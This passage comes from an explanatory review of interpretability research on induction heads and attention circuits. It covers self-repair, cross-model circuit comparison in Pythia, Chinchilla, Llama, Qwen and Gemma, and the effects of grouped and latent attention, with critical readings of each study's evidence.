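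The 2022 experiments fixed the attention patterns, so later heads couldn't redirect their attention to compensate for a removed head. In a model with MLP layers, the neurons can still compensate. The later studies of larger models let heads respond too, and those models have many more layers that can compensate. A small effect from removing a head in a large model is therefore weaker evidence that the head is unimportant than the same effect in a two-layer attention-only model.

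Self-repair could in principle partly explain Yin and Steinhardt's finding that induction heads hardly matter for few-shot accuracy in large models. They removed up to 20% of the heads, which probably included many backup induction heads. But a backup head that becomes active only when the main heads are missing could have a low induction score in the intact model, and therefore not be removed. The remaining function-vector heads could also compensate.

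Changing the training, as Şahin and colleagues did, avoids this kind of repair because there is no finished circuit to remove. But it also gives the model time to learn another solution, so it shows what a model can do without strong copying, not what an ordinary model does. *Mechanistic Data Attribution* reports a related effect from changing the training data. In Pythia-14M, the heads' induction scores mostly moved in the same direction, but in Pythia-160M some heads became stronger as others weakened. This compensation came from changes to the weights, unlike self-repair, which happens within a single forward pass of a trained model.

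## Comparing circuits across model sizes and architectures

Large models contain heads that pass the behavioural test for induction, but this doesn't show that they have the same circuit as a two-layer model. Researchers can't match heads by position, because the order of heads within a layer is arbitrary. The third head in one model need not correspond to the third head in another, even if both models have the same design and training text. Trott therefore proposes five ways in which parts of two models can match. He takes the idea from neurophysiology, where researchers compare cells by features such as gene expression, timing and connections.

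| Axis | What has to match | What this would mean for induction heads |
|---|---|---|
| Function | What the part does | Heads in both models continue repeated random tokens |
| Development | When it forms in training | The heads form after a similar number of tokens |
| Position | Its layer, or its relative depth | The heads sit about halfway through both models |
| Relation | How it interacts with other parts | The heads get their keys from previous-token heads |
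| Configuration | Its place or structure in weight space | The heads' weights occupy a similar region |

Trott treats shared function as the minimum requirement for calling two circuits the same. Shared function alone is a weak standard, since Adhikari's two-head circuit and GPT-2 Small's 26-head circuit both pick out the name that was not repeated. If two circuits also match on other axes, a detailed finding about one model is more likely to hold for the other.

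### Previous-token heads in 36 Pythia models

Trott tested development and position on previous-token heads. He used nine training runs, each with a different random seed, at each of four Pythia sizes (14, 70, 160 and 410 million parameters). For a sentence of $n$ tokens, he scored head $h$ by its average attention to the preceding token:

$$R_h = \frac{1}{n-1}\sum_{i=2}^{n} A^h_{i,\,i-1}$$

He then followed the highest-scoring head in each model through training. At all four sizes, strong attention to the previous token emerged at around step 1,000, after about 2 billion tokens. A single curve fitted to all 36 models explained 95% of the variation in their highest scores. In larger models, the scores started to rise slightly earlier, climbed more steeply and peaked higher.

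The layer where the strongest heads formed was less consistent. In Pythia-14M, it was layer 3 in some runs and layer 4 in others. Agreement across model sizes was limited, with some sign of a peak in the middle layers.

Nine runs per size is an improvement on Olsson and colleagues' one run per model, but all four Pythia sizes were trained on the same number of tokens per step, in passages of the same length. Aoyama and colleagues found that these two settings predict when induction heads begin to form, and the same settings may also determine when previous-token heads form. The similar timing might therefore not hold for models trained with other settings.

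Larger models may also have higher peaks partly because they have more heads. Pythia-70M has 48 heads and Pythia-160M has 144, so the larger model has three times as many chances to produce one very high score. Trott measured only where heads attend, not what they contribute to the models' predictions.

### The same algorithm with different heads

In *LLM Circuit Analyses Are Consistent Across Training and Scale*, Tigges, Hanna and colleagues (2024) compared whole circuits for four simple tasks in Pythia models with 70 million to 2.8 billion parameters. The tasks included the English name task and completing "The war lasted from the year 1732 to the year 17" with a later year. At each of 154 points in training, they estimated how much every connection between components mattered, then searched for the smallest set of connections that preserved at least 80% of the model's performance.

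Models of different sizes tended to learn each task after a similar number of tokens, and beyond a certain size, larger models didn't learn faster. On the name task, the 6.9- and 12-billion-parameter models learned at about the same pace as Pythia-160M. In most models, induction heads emerged soon after 2 billion tokens. Name-mover heads, which copy the correct name to the end of the sentence, followed between 2 and 8 billion tokens.

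The functions of individual heads changed during training. In Pythia-160M, one head became a name mover after 4 billion tokens and suddenly stopped being one at 30 billion. Near the end of training, the main head for predicting the next item in a series, such as "Friday" after "Thursday", also lost that function, while a head six layers later became better at it. The model's performance on the tasks hardly changed.

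To see whether the algorithm had changed, Tigges and colleagues split the name circuit into three steps. Some heads detect the repeated name, others pass this information on, and a last group raises the correct name's logit or lowers the other name's. For each step, they compared the effect of disrupting the expected heads with that of disrupting every head that could supply the same information. For example, if disrupting the expected heads lowers the preference for the correct name by 3 and disrupting all of them lowers it by 4, the expected heads account for 75% of the effect. The shares were generally above 50%, and above 70% for the last step. They stayed stable after the circuit formed and were also high in larger models.

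The circuits still differed in detail. The larger models' circuits had a type of head that attends to earlier copies of the current token, which Pythia-160M's circuit lacked. Copy-suppression heads, which lower the logits of words that have already appeared, improve performance on this task in Pythia but hurt it in GPT-2 Small.

The stability is good evidence that the core algorithm persists, but the measures test for steps that the researchers already expected and could miss an extra step that only a larger model uses. Tigges and colleagues also chose tasks that small models can do, which makes similar circuits across sizes more likely. They report that larger models have larger circuits, with correlations between 0.6 and 0.9 depending on the task. Since Pythia has only six model sizes in the range studied, only the 0.9 correlation would be statistically significant.

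### A circuit with no smaller counterpart

Some abilities appear only in large models, so small models have no corresponding circuit to compare. In *Does Circuit Analysis Interpretability Scale?*, Lieberum, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) studied how Chinchilla, a 70-billion-parameter model from Google DeepMind, answers multiple-choice questions. Chinchilla chose the right letter 68% of the time. The 7-billion-parameter version did so 26% of the time, about the same as guessing, though its accuracy rose to 32% when the researchers scored the text of the answers instead of the letters.

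The usual tools worked on the large model. The researchers calculated each component's direct contribution to the logits of A, B, C and D, and found that 45 components (32 heads and 13 MLP layers) supplied 80% of the total positive contribution. When they copied the outputs of these components from one question into the model's run on another, the model mostly gave the first question's answer.

In Chinchilla, the most interesting heads attend from the end of the prompt to the correct letter and copy it. Earlier heads bring information about the correct answer to the end of the prompt, and the copying heads use it in their queries to find the matching letter. An induction-like circuit might instead have stored each letter at the text of its answer and attended there.

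It was harder to establish what these queries and keys represent. Lieberum and colleagues compressed them to three dimensions without losing performance on ordinary questions, and guessed that the dimensions encoded an item's position in a list. But when they replaced A, B, C and D with random capital letters, the compressed version recovered only a third to a half of the loss. The heads seem to represent both the position in the list and something specific to the usual letters.

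Lieberum and colleagues showed that methods from small models can find important components in Chinchilla, which has 5,120 heads, but they did not show that a small model's circuit recurs there. They suspect that models with 7 billion parameters can't answer multiple-choice questions because such questions are rare in the training text, not because the operation is difficult. If so, a small model trained on many of these questions might form a circuit that researchers could compare with Chinchilla's.

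### Signs of induction in three model families

In *Universal Response and Emergence of Induction in LLMs*, Luick (2024) looked for induction in Gemma-2-2B, Llama-3.2-3B and GPT-2-XL without identifying individual heads. He shrank the residual stream slightly at one token's position at the start of the model, then measured how much this changed the residual stream at later positions, layer by layer. The input was a sequence of 64 random tokens, repeated.

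Suppose Luick disturbs the first "seven" in a shorter sequence, "lamp, seven, whose, granite, lamp, seven". A mechanism that links identical tokens will pass the disturbance to the second "seven", four positions later. An induction mechanism will pass it to the second "lamp", three positions later, because the model predicts "seven" there. If the sequence repeats after 64 tokens instead of four, these distances are 64 and 63.

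In all three models, the strongest response moved from 64 to 63 as layer depth increased. The shift happened mainly between layers 15 and 20 of Gemma's 26, and more gradually between layers 15 and 30 of GPT-2-XL's 48. In Llama, the peak moved back and forth in the early layers before settling. "Emergence" in the paper's title refers to this change across layers, not to changes during training.

In Gemma, the attention and MLP layers contributed almost equally to the response. MLP layers can't move information between positions, so they must have amplified or transformed what attention heads had already brought to each position. Luick's results are evidence that the three models share a function, and they indicate roughly where it appears. They don't show which heads produce it or whether those heads work the same way across models.

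### Induction by position

GPT-2 is a good example of why that matters. Olsson and colleagues call the position-based induction they saw signs of there pointer arithmetic. In "lamp, seven, whose, granite, lamp", it would work as follows:

1. At the second "lamp", an earlier head attends to the first "lamp" and copies its position, 1, into the residual stream.
2. The induction head turns this into a query for the next position, 2.
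3. It attends to position 2 and copies "seven".

The result is the same as in the usual circuit, but almost everything before it differs:

| | Usual circuit | Position-based circuit |
|---|---|---|
| The earlier head attends to | The previous token | An earlier copy of the current token |
| It copies | Which token it found | Where it found the token |
| The induction head uses this in its | Keys | Queries |

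On Trott's axes, the two circuits have the same function but differ in relation. Neither the behavioural test on repeated random tokens nor Luick's method can distinguish them. A search of the weights for K-composition with a previous-token head would find the usual circuit and miss the other.

Anthropic's small models can't learn the position-based circuit because their residual stream holds no position information for the earlier head to copy. This design choice was unrelated to size or MLP layers, but it ruled out one possible answer to the question the models were meant to help answer.

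It is unclear how much this omission matters for current models, because Olsson and colleagues describe the evidence only briefly. Llama, Gemma, Qwen and Pythia also use position inside attention instead of adding it to the residual stream, so Anthropic's small models resemble them more closely in this respect than GPT-2 does.

### Predicting a larger model's circuit

If circuits match across sizes, a small model should help researchers find the important components of a larger one. Shao, Cohen and colleagues tested this on Llama-3 and Qwen-2.5 models in *Differentiable Faithfulness Alignment for Cross-Model Circuit Transfer* (2026). They scored each attention head and MLP layer in the smaller model by its importance to a task, then multiplied these scores by a learned matrix to get a score for every component of the larger model. For Llama-3 1B and 3B, the matrix maps 528 component scores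 to 700.

To learn the table, they converted each predicted score into a number $m_j$ between 0 and 1 and ran the larger model with a mixture of two activations for each component $j$:

$$\tilde{A}_j = m_j\,A_j^{\text{clean}} + (1 - m_j)\,A_j^{\text{corrupted}}$$

The clean activation comes from the real prompt, and the corrupted one comes from a prompt with the important information changed. Training adjusts the table so that the model's output stays close to normal while as few components as possible keep their clean activations.

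The best test trained the table on five tasks and applied it to a sixth. Circuits predicted for Llama-3 3B from the 1B model scored 0.44 on average, compared with 0.38 for circuits found directly in the 3B model and 0.25 for circuits predicted with a random table. Shuffling the 1B model's scores usually made the predictions much worse, so the method uses information from the smaller model.

The results were weaker for other pairs. For a multiple-choice task, Shao and colleagues divide the predicted circuit's score by that of the directly found circuit. This makes weak results look better than they are, because even a random table scores at least 0.25. The last column below subtracts the random score from both figures first:

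| Models | Random table | Predicted | Found directly | Reported recovery | Recovery above random |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3, 1B to 3B | 0.25 | 0.48 | 0.47 | 103% | 105% |
| Llama-3, 1B to 8B | 0.25 | 0.51 | 1.02 | 50% | 34% |
| Llama-3, 3B to 8B | 0.25 | 0.46 | 1.02 | 45% | 27% |
| Qwen-2.5, 0.5B to 1.5B | 0.25 | 0.30 | 1.07 | 28% | 6% |
| Qwen-2.5, 0.5B to 3B | 0.25 | 0.37 | 1.13 | 33% | 14% |
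| Qwen-2.5, 1.5B to 3B | 0.28 | 0.33 | 1.13 | 29% | 6% |

On this task, almost nothing useful carried over in two of the three Qwen pairs. The one complete success depends partly on a weak comparison, because the direct method did less than half as well on the 3B Llama model as on the 8B one. The test set had only 50 questions, and each predicted figure is the best of several training setups.

Training the table requires repeated experiments on the larger model, so the smaller model alone doesn't predict the circuit. None of the six tasks tests induction directly, but induction would be a natural next test because researchers already have a standard way to check the answer.

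### Grouped and latent attention

Many recent models save memory by having heads share keys and values. In grouped-query attention, each head computes its own queries, but several heads use the same keys and values. Venkatesh (2026), in *Architecture, Not Scale*, argues that this design concentrates circuits in fewer heads, which would make large models easier to study than their size suggests. He compared three Pythia models, which use standard attention, with three Qwen2.5 models, which use grouped-query attention, and counted how many heads he had to remove to do 80% of the possible damage to a task:

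| Model | Names | Induction | Facts known to all models in the family |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-160M | 5 | More than 20 | 135 |
| Pythia-1.4B | 2 | 22 | 50 |
| Pythia-6.9B | 3 | 28 | 93 |
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 1 | 6 | 1 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 1 | 6 | 1 |

The gap between the families is large and doesn't close with size, but it has several possible causes. Venkatesh acknowledges that the families also differ in training data, tokenizer and training recipe. Separating these causes would require training two models identically except for the type of attention. He also used different prompt formats for the factual questions. With three models per family, the comparison is closer to a sample of two families than of six models.

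The counts may not measure the same thing either. Venkatesh explains that removing one shared set of keys and values disrupts every head that uses it. In Qwen2.5-1.5B, six heads share each set, so six removals could affect 36 of its 336 heads. The 22 removals in Pythia-1.4B affect 22 of 384. By this count, Qwen's induction circuit is no more concentrated than Pythia's.

In the two larger Qwen models, the most important head for both names and facts is in the first layer. Every later layer depends on the first, so removing a first-layer head might damage the model's general processing of its input instead of a circuit for one task. Venkatesh's control for the name task removed random heads from middle layers, which doesn't test this possibility.

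Some results also conflict. The text gives eight as the number of removals needed to break factual recall in Qwen2.5-0.5B, but the results table gives one. Pythia-160M showed no working induction in this test, although *Reading Without a Reader* found that removing the model's strongest induction head significantly reduced copying.

Latent attention, which DeepSeek introduced, saves memory by compressing the information for all the heads' keys and values in a layer into one short vector. S, Sojitra and Chauhan (2026), in *Through the Bottleneck*, trained a 24-layer model with latent attention and 114 million parameters and found five induction heads, all in layer 12. They suggest that sharing a compressed vector makes it more efficient for induction heads to form in the same layer.

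This result comes from one training run of one model, with no standard-attention model trained on the same data. Induction heads can also be concentrated in one layer without latent attention, as they are in the last layer of Olsson and colleagues' small attention-only models. The researchers identified the heads by their attention on short children's stories rather than on repeated random tokens, and the scores were only 0.19 to 0.25, so some of the five heads might fail the standard test. S and colleagues recommend repeating the experiment with other random seeds and a matched standard-attention model.
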